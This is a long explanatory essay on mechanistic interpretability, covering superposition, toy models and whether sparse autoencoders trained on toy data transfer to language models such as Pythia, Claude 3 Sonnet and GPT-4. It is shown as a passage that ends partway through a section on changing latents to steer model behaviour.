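# Whether decomposition methods developed on toy models transfer to large language model activations, and what scaling them requires

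## Activations, features and toy models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain any information about the text that affects the prediction.

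Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's activations and weights how it gets from input to output. Much of the field relies on decomposition, which means splitting the activations or weights into parts simple enough for a person to understand one at a time. Researchers usually develop a decomposition method on a small artificial case whose correct parts they already know, then apply it to a language model, where nobody knows the correct parts. They disagree about what this second step has achieved.

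Neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activation in some layers, rarely have a single meaning, so they work poorly as the parts even though they are the obvious candidates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older vision network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. They are hard to interpret even though experimenters have full access to them. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that an experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input.

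### Features as directions

An alternative is to look for meaning in directions instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, their directions add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried this on an image network. They added its representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball and got something close to its representation of a picture with both. Adding the raw pixels instead gives a blurry double exposure.

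Written out, the assumption is a linear model of activations:

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero on any one token, because most features are irrelevant to most tokens. Bricken and colleagues use the same idea, but they add a constant vector to the sum and treat the result as an approximation of $x$.

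The formula allows more features than dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, which leads to polysemantic neurons. The overlap also causes interference, because a reading taken along one feature's direction picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it.

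Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features each lie along their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues found another counterexample, in which a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for either of two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

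### Five features in two dimensions

To show that superposition does occur, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to inspect completely. In the notation above, the input is a list of feature strengths $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into an activation of only $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

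$$x = Wa, \qquad \hat a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions $f_j$, so the first step is the linear model. The second step takes the dot product of $x$ with each $f_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_j I_j (a_j - \hat a_j)^2$ over many inputs, where $I_j$ is the importance the experimenter assigns to feature $j$.

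One toy model has five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. At zero sparsity, the trained network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it keeps all five as the points of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which reworks the model with equally important features, classifies these outcomes by the number of features represented. Up to $m$ features can stay at right angles, more than $m$ must overlap, and at $n$ the representation is full.

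Some arithmetic shows why sparsity makes the difference. Let the five arrows have length one and stand 72 degrees apart, and let a feature that is present have strength 1. These are the readings before the bias and the ReLU:

| Reading along | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| $f_2$ | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| $f_3$ | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| $f_4$ | −0.81 | −0.50 |
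| $f_5$ | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes the two negative readings without changing the true one. A bias of about −0.31 would also remove the two false positives. It would lower the true reading to 0.69, but longer arrows can make up for that. The trained pentagons follow this pattern, as Elhage and colleagues report a slightly negative bias and arrows that do not end on the unit circle. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the method fails because the largest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an empty input.

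So the pentagon helps only if features rarely occur together. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are present on about 8% of inputs. This rises to 26% at 80% sparsity and 100% at zero sparsity. The ReLU is just as important, because without it the network cannot discard the negative readings, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets, with the formula $D_i = \|f_i\|^2 / \sum_j (\hat f_i \cdot f_j)^2$, where $\hat f_i$ is $f_i$ scaled to length one. For the pentagon, the squares in the first column of the table sum to 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In larger networks, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, features clustered at fractions like this one: three quarters for a tetrahedron, two thirds for a triangle, and a half for an opposite pair. Elhage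 and colleagues were suspicious of such neat results. They thought it likely that some of the geometry was peculiar to the toy model, and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

The directions can be read from the toy network's weights. Someone who has only the activations must instead find the $f_j$ and the $a_j$ from many vectors $x$. In general, a short vector does not determine a longer list of strengths, so the problem is solvable only because the list is sparse. Finding an exact solution is computationally intractable in general, so researchers approximate.

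The standard approximation is the sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a list $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and there are normally many more latents than dimensions; for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results. All these directions together form the dictionary. If everything goes well the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions $f_j$ and the latents are the strengths $a_j$. Training minimises

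$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

This penalty also makes latents too small. Suppose a latent $z$ has the right direction for an activation of true strength $a$. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ rather than at $a$. The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models, where it also lets the experimenter choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$.

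Two numbers usually describe the result. L0, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it, is the average number of non-zero latents per token, which for a TopK autoencoder is just $k$. Explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

It equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always returns the average activation.

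Neither number measures whether the dictionary contains the right directions. In the pentagon example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point of the plane exactly, with at most two active at a time. Explained variance is 1, yet the dictionary matches at most one of the five features. It is less sparse than the true description, since it nearly always needs two latents where the true description often needs one. But sparsity can also mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ would reconstruct perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the space, but would reveal no structure.

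### Clustering by k-means

Clustering starts from a different picture, in which activations fall into groups and the group is the part worth finding. The best-known method, k-means, looks for $K$ centroids $c_1, \dots, c_K$ that minimise

$$J = \sum_i \|x_i - c_{s(i)}\|_2^2$$

where $s(i)$ is the cluster of activation $x_i$. It begins with $K$ provisional centroids. It assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can raise $J$, so the procedure settles, though where it settles depends on the starting centroids.

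K-means reconstructs an activation as its assigned centroid, so explained variance applies to k-means as well. But it represents the whole activation with that one centroid, without scaling it or adding others. On the pentagon data, a sparse autoencoder could describe features 1 and 3 together with two latents it already has, whereas k-means would need another centroid for the combination, and five features allow ten such pairs.

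### Why researchers use toy cases

The artificial cases are toy data and toy models. Toy data are vectors that the experimenter makes without a network, by choosing the directions $f_j$, drawing their strengths at random and adding up the scaled directions. A toy model is a trained network, like that of Elhage and colleagues. The experimenter chooses its inputs and task, but training determines the directions, including their pentagon arrangement in that model.

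In both cases there is a ground truth to compare with. For toy data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, pairs learned directions with true ones, each used at most once, and averages how well the partners align:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of true features, and $d_j$ the direction of latent $j$. This measures feature recovery, so the four-latent dictionary would score poorly on it even though it does well on explained variance. A toy model can also provide a known correct decomposition of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argues that the true mechanisms of Elhage and colleagues' network are the single columns of $W$, each written as a matrix that is zero everywhere else, because removing the columns of absent features hardly changes the output.

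The true features of a language model are unknown, so the same score can't be computed. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers instead rely on proxies, such as how easily people can interpret what a method finds. Toy models may also differ from language models, because toy features are typically independent and one-dimensional, and real features may be neither.

### Three senses of transfer

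When someone claims that a method transfers from toy cases to language models, the claim may be about fit, about diagnostics or about mechanism.

Transfer of fit means that the method reconstructs real activations well with few active parts. A stricter test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

Diagnostics transfer when the method's measurements and failures look the same on language model activations as they did on toy data. One example is shrinkage, which two lines of algebra predict. Shi and colleagues describe a later autoencoder design that removes this kind of bias on language models by applying the penalty only to the decision about whether a latent is active. When diagnostics match in this way, it is evidence that the toy case captures something about the method. It is weaker evidence about the language model,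 because the penalty would shrink latents whatever the activations contained.

Transfer of mechanism means that the parts the method finds are the parts the model computes with. This claim matters most for understanding a network, and good reconstruction does not establish it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Near the bottom, one can read the feature's value from the activation. At the top, an account built from features correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Recovering a direction falls in between and does not by itself show how the network uses that direction. Bricken and colleagues warned that a decomposition method can be too powerful, because it may extract information from the activations that the model's own later layers could not. This was one reason they chose the sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is about as simple as a layer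 of the model. They left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Researchers hold four positions on how far transfer has gone. The first is that sparse autoencoders already transfer, since they find interpretable latents in language models and keep improving with size. Much of the support for this comes from Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that passing the standard tests proves little, because autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values match fully trained ones. A third group holds that activations gather in clusters or regions, which sums of a few directions describe badly. Proponents of parameter decomposition, the approach of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, would split the weights instead of the activations, arguing that the weights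 carry out the computation.

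## The first attempt to carry a toy result to a language model

Elhage and colleagues had shown that a network can put features into superposition. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published an interim report on whether a sparse autoencoder could recover those features from the activations alone. It worked on toy data, but when they tried it on a small language model, they could not tell whether it had worked.

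The toy result slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder can reach a low loss with the wrong directions, as the four-latent dictionary did for the pentagon.

### Toy data and autoencoder

The team drew 512 feature directions at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions, giving twice as many features as dimensions. To make each data vector, they switched on an average of about five features, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added up the scaled directions. They made some features more common than others and made the features' probabilities of being present correlate with one another.

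This is a mild form of superposition. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/16. With five features present, the interference on any one reading is therefore about 0.07, compared with an average feature strength of 0.5. In the pentagon, the dot products were 0.31 and −0.81.

The autoencoder was close to the basic version in the previous section:

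$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = Dc, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{h}\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\|c\|_1$$

Here $h$ is the number of dimensions, $J$ the number of latents and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and the team fixed their length at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making every latent smaller and every direction longer. Dividing the penalty by $J$ caused trouble later.

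### Mean max cosine similarity

To score feature recovery, the team used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature $F_g$, one finds the most similar learned direction $D_j$, then averages over all $G$ features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(D_j, F_g)$$

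Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the dictionary's learned directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. All four vectors have length one, so their cosine similarities are their dot products. The first feature has cosine similarities of 1 and 0 with the learned directions, so its maximum is 1. The second has 0.6 and 0.8, so its maximum is 0.8. The MMCS is the mean of these maxima, 0.9.

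If the dictionary instead contains only the direction $(0.894, 0.447)$, which lies halfway between the two features, its cosine with each is 0.894, so the MMCS is 0.894. This is nearly the same score as the first dictionary's, even though the first contains one feature exactly and this one contains neither. A group of readers asked to see the individual maxima for a similar reason, as a middling average could mean that every feature was partly found or that only some were found. MMCS also does not penalise redundant copies of a feature, a weakness the team acknowledged.

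High scores are harder to get by chance when there are more dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the best match to a given direction among 512 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.2, so a score near 1 on the toy data could not be due to chance.

The trained autoencoders scored near 1 when the penalty $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3, according to Robert Huben's *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. The dictionary needed at least as many latents as there were true features, but up to about eight times as many also worked well. That tolerance mattered for the next step because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

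### Three diagnostics for use without ground truth

Computing MMCS requires the true features, which are unknown for a language model, so the team needed other ways to choose $\alpha$ and $J$. They proposed three and tested each on the toy data first.

One was to count dead latents (the report calls them dead neurons), which never activate. Suppose the dictionary has 600 latents for 512 features. If two latents point roughly along the same feature, the more accurate one reconstructs the data better for the same penalty. Training increasingly uses that latent to represent the feature, and the penalty pushes the other's activation towards zero. So dead latents should start to appear once the dictionary has more latents than there are features, and they did on the toy data.

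Another diagnostic, "loss stickiness", tracked how the two terms of the loss change as the penalty rises. If the dictionary is too small, the L1 term falls steadily. If it is large enough, the autoencoder finds much the same directions over some range of penalties, and the losses change little. For example, with 512 latents in 256 dimensions, the shrinkage formula from the previous section puts a latent with exactly the right direction and a true strength of 0.5 at 0.4925 when $\alpha$ is 0.03 and at 0.425 when $\alpha$ is 0.3. A tenfold increase in the penalty therefore lowers it by about a seventh. The team combined the logarithms of both losses into one plot, which was hard to read even for toy data, and Huben says this diagnostic is less clear to him.

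The remaining diagnostic compares dictionaries with each other. It involves training autoencoders of several sizes and computing the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, using the larger dictionary in place of the true features. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree. The team reasoned that a dictionary that is too small would learn blends of features that the larger one keeps apart. Two that are both too large would contain latents that died before settling on any feature and so match nothing. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size.

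The team reported that it did. But to Huben, the same plot seemed to show agreement peaking at half the right size, with 256 latents for 512 features. He conjectured that a small dictionary learns the most common features correctly and leaves out the rest, instead of learning blends. If he is right, high agreement is evidence that the latents are real features, but only weak evidence of how many features are missing.

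Researchers have kept looking for signals of this sort. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proposes choosing L0 by measuring how much the learned directions overlap with each other. On toy data with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the overlap was lowest at roughly the true L0. Like the three diagnostics of 2022, this measure has to be validated on data where the correct answer is known.

### The six-layer language model

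The team trained their own language model, a transformer with six layers and 31 million parameters. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called the MLP, which adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. The residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP had 1,024 neurons. The team trained autoencoders on the MLP activations and drew the same three plots as before. They wrote that the plots should look similar if the toy data were a good model of the real data.

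The language model results did not look like the toy results. In the second layer, which the team considered roughly representative, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. Taken at face value, this meant the layer had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension of the residual stream, compared with two per dimension in the toy data. The loss plot showed a sharp drop at around 1,000 latents and a flat region at around 32,000, but no clear peaks to indicate the right dictionary size. Agreement between dictionaries was low throughout, so autoencoders of different sizes were often learning quite different directions. The only sign of higher agreement was a faint band that might have continued past the largest size tested.

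The diagnostics had failed to transfer, which left the question of mechanism open. Without a trustworthy way to choose a size and penalty, the team could not say whether any of their dictionaries contained the model's features.

The team suggested that the autoencoders might have been too small or might not have finished training. The losses had nearly stopped falling, but the directions could still have been changing. The toy data might also have been unrealistic. Real activations might contain noise that the toy data lacked, and MLP activations are usually positive, whereas the toy directions had negative entries as often as positive ones. The toy data also had only twice as many features as dimensions, and its correlations and frequencies might have been wrong. The most serious possibility was that the language model had no consistent features to find, perhaps because a spread of directions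 describes a feature better than a single direction does. The team thought they could imitate this by adding jitter to each direction in the toy data.

Only the last explanation would count against the method itself, and the three plots were not enough to distinguish it from the others. The absence of dead latents, for example, could mean that there were a very large number of features, that the spare latents had not yet had time to die, or that they were fitting noise. A commenter suggested a useful control, running the method on data that clearly lack many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters, to see whether it "found" features anyway. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the result. Another commenter asked why the team had placed the feature directions by hand instead of training a toy model and decoding its representation. Sharkey replied that random directions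 in many dimensions come close to the spread-out arrangements such a model learns, but he liked a further suggestion to train a model that computes with features in superposition.

### The warning about cost

The figure of 100,000 features also led the team to doubt that the method could ever be practical. Their autoencoders were already many times larger than the MLPs they studied. They warned that if the ratio of features to dimensions held or grew, extracting the features of the largest models might take more compute than training the models. As an alternative, they considered building models without superposition. Later compute estimates rest on much better evidence.

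Sharkey later regretted giving the number. The report had called the evidence very weak and tentative, but he had the impression that many people read too much into it anyway. He thought it might have been better to leave out either the number or all of the language model results. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained.

Undertraining can make features appear to be in superposition even in a toy model with room to represent them separately. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. Yet when each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition. Rare features occur in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly, and training that is long enough for common features ends too soon for rare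 ones. The undertrained network was the toy model, not an autoencoder, but an autoencoder learning rare features would face the same shortage of examples.

Sharkey also regretted dividing the penalty by the number of latents, $J$. Doubling $J$ halved the penalty on activity in each latent, so the team had to double $\alpha$ to keep the penalty the same. The diagonal lines in their plots of $\alpha$ against dictionary size turned out to be only an effect of this scaling.

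### A smaller model and harder toy data

In April 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, reported a second try. They changed both sides of the comparison.

| | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toy features and dimensions | 512 in 256 | 512 in 64 |
| Fall-off in feature frequency | Exponential | Power law |
| Model's residual width | 256 | 16 |
| Model's MLP width | 1,024 | 64 |
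| Tentative number of features | Over 100,000 | 512 to 1,024 |

In the update, the toy data and the language model gave much more similar plots for dead latents and for agreement between dictionaries. The team had dropped loss stickiness. They blamed the earlier mismatch on severe undertraining. That may be right, but the update can't confirm it, because the language model was also far smaller and the toy data far more crowded. The new estimate of 512 to 1,024 features is eight to sixteen per neuron, and the toy data had eight per dimension, so part of the improvement may have come from choosing a model and a toy case that resembled each other.

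The update also described what the latents responded to. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on decimal points in inequalities. The team estimated that about 600 latents were easy to label. But in a random sample of 31, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and some of the others also responded to odd mixtures. One responded to both "rational" and "terrorist", perhaps because the words share letters. The method therefore found some clean features in a real model, along with others that were no cleaner than neurons.

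### Replication

Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham repeated the toy half of the experiment in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. The original code was proprietary, so they wrote and published their own, and they reproduced the plots for recovery, dead latents and agreement between dictionaries. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the toy result. These replications left little doubt that an L1 autoencoder recovers the directions in this kind of data. But they all generated the data in the same way, so they could not show that it resembled a language model's activations.

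Cunningham and Riggs then studied a small transformer of their own, with a residual width of 32 and 128 neurons in each MLP. As readers of the first report had asked, they looked at the individual similarities that the MMCS averages, and found two separate groups of latents. Some had a nearly identical partner in a larger dictionary, while others had a best match of about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give. Most latents were in the first group when the dictionary had 512 latents and in the second when it had 2,048, although the number of well-matched latents had grown.

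As a dictionary grows, the number of stable latents can rise while average agreement falls, because the number of unmatched latents rises faster. The low MMCS found in 2022 therefore does not rule out a core of directions that autoencoders find repeatedly. Undertraining explained only part of the remaining disagreement. Longer training increased agreement, but so slowly that it was unclear whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge.

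### From tiny models to Pythia

Until then, the language models used had been small ones built for the purpose. Cunningham et al. (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two existing models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream instead of the MLPs, and cited the toy result as evidence that an L1 penalty can recover ground-truth features. They asked whether the latents were easier to interpret and more useful than other directions, and no longer tried to establish the true number of features.

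An automated procedure from OpenAI measured interpretability. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a latent is strongly active and writes a description of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's activity, token by token, on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as responding to the letter "W" and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

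Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents with individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two older methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis finds directions along which the values are least like a bell curve. In the early layers the latents scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage. The researchers suggested that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not take into account.

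The measure had given inconsistent results in an earlier comparison on layer 2 of Pythia-70M. The latents scored no better than the raw coordinates when strongly activating and random fragments were pooled, but they scored better on each type separately. Some raw coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A vague description like "numeric values" distinguishes that passage from a random one, so it can produce a good correlation even if it doesn't help predict which tokens within the passage matter. A second check tested whether the latents' bias and ReLU, which cut out weak activity, raise scores by themselves. Applying the same bias and ReLU treatment to random directions did not noticeably improve their pooled scores.

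High scores show that people (or GPT-4) can describe when a latent is active, but they don't show that the model uses it. All the baselines were also directions in a trained model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later examined untrained models.

The best early evidence about mechanism came from editing activations. The test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a variant with a different name in place of Bob, recorded the latents, and copied some of their values into the run on the original sentence. They then measured how close the predictions came to those for the variant. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed fewer and smaller edits with latents than with principal components to get equally close. A dictionary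 trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage depended at least partly on sparsity. This shows that the latents isolate information the model uses for this task better than principal components do. The result covers one narrow task and doesn't show that the latents are the units in which the model computes.

The results on fit were much weaker. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the reconstructions lost a lot of information that the later layers needed.

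The earlier diagnostics also worked poorly on Pythia. In 2022 the autoencoders trained on the second layer's MLP had no dead latents, but those trained on Pythia's MLPs often had too many. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret. By the 2022 reasoning, the layer would then have fewer features than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues treated the dead latents as a fault in training, which is more plausible but means that dead latents could not be used to count features. The curve of reconstruction error against sparsity also had no bend to mark the right penalty. After the first report, researchers at Anthropic had likewise found clear bends on synthetic data and none on real data. Cunningham and colleagues took the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into sparse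 parts, though they said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

Concern about compute had eased, at least at this size. One training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took under an hour on a single GPU. Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to stay central to the field, but he now thought that they probably did not learn the features that matter most to how a network functions, and that those they did learn were probably too fine-grained. Bricken and colleagues, working in parallel at Anthropic, trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model, which made undertraining a much less likely explanation for any flaws in what they learned.

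## The case that sparse autoencoders already transfer

On Pythia, Cunningham and colleagues had found latents that were often easy to read, but the reconstructions were poor and many latents were dead. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI then ran the same method with far more data, on models up to the size of GPT-4. The argument from their results to transfer runs as follows:

1. People can read the latents, because a short description matches the text on which a latent is active.
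2. Changing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the way the description predicts.
3. Dictionaries improve as they grow.
4. Therefore the latents are features that the model really has.

Critics argue that the first three claims don't establish the fourth, because all three could be true of a dictionary that doesn't contain the parts the model computes with.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer partly because they expected such a small model to have relatively few features, which a dictionary of practical size might cover. A latent's effect on such a model's output is also nearly linear, so it is easy to calculate. It was an open question whether the method would work on a commercial model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.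 Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through |
| Latents | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
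| Dead latents | 4% (dictionary of 4,096) | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |

On Claude 3 Sonnet, all three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

The main technical obstacle, shown in the last row of the table, is dead latents. A latent that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no error signal to correct it and it stays dead. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by resampling, which meant periodically resetting the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The problem returned at the scale of Claude 3 Sonnet, where nearly two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

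Gao and colleagues made two changes. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that at the beginning of training a latent is active on inputs that resemble what it adds to the reconstruction. They also gave dead latents a job. Let $e = x - \hat x$ be the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat e\|_2^2$$

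where $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild that leftover part using only dead latents, typically the 512 that come closest to being active. The coefficient $\alpha$ is small, usually 1/32. The extra term pushes dead latents towards whatever the live ones are missing, and it adds only about 10% to the compute. In tests on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, up to 90% of latents died when the team took no countermeasures. With both changes, 7% died in the GPT-4 dictionary. That leaves about 15 million live latents, compared with about 12 million in the Claude dictionary that was nominally twice the size.

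The improvement is good for the method, but it also counts against the 2022 hope that dead latents could be used to estimate how many features a model has, because the share of latents that die depends heavily on how the autoencoder is trained.

### Whether people can read the latents

The most detailed evidence on single latents comes from the one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues picked contexts that a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic text. In the examples shown, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which a different latent covered.

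A dictionary is of interest mainly if it finds features that the model's own neurons don't isolate, as it did with the Arabic latent. The neuron whose activity best matched this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was a small part of that mixture. An analyst who looked only at neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

These latents were hand-picked, so the team also scored a random selection. One researcher rated how well a description fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which it was. He rated 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons. The examples covered the whole range of activity because many polysemantic neurons look clean when one sees only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.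 In an automated version, Claude described each latent or neuron and then used the description to judge which next tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Results on Claude 3 Sonnet were similar, with more abstract latents. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and an automated procedure again found the latents significantly easier to describe.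 For 82% of the latents sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity.

Most of this evidence concerns specificity, meaning that the described thing is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity, meaning that the latent is active when the described thing is present, is harder to test because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept. Templeton and colleagues checked it for the bridge but had no general method. The difference matters for any claim to know what a latent represents. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" was too broad, but it scored highly because it covered every active case. Overly broad descriptions become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Gao and colleagues also report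 that many of the random examples on which their latents were active, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### Whether changing a latent changes behaviour

The strongest evidence for transfer is a match between a latent's description and its effect on the model's output. A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, not from what the rest of the model does with them, so such a match is independent evidence that could not come from patterns in the text alone.

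In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero while the model read a passage. The model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. When they fixed a latent this way, the text the model generated generally matched the latent's description.

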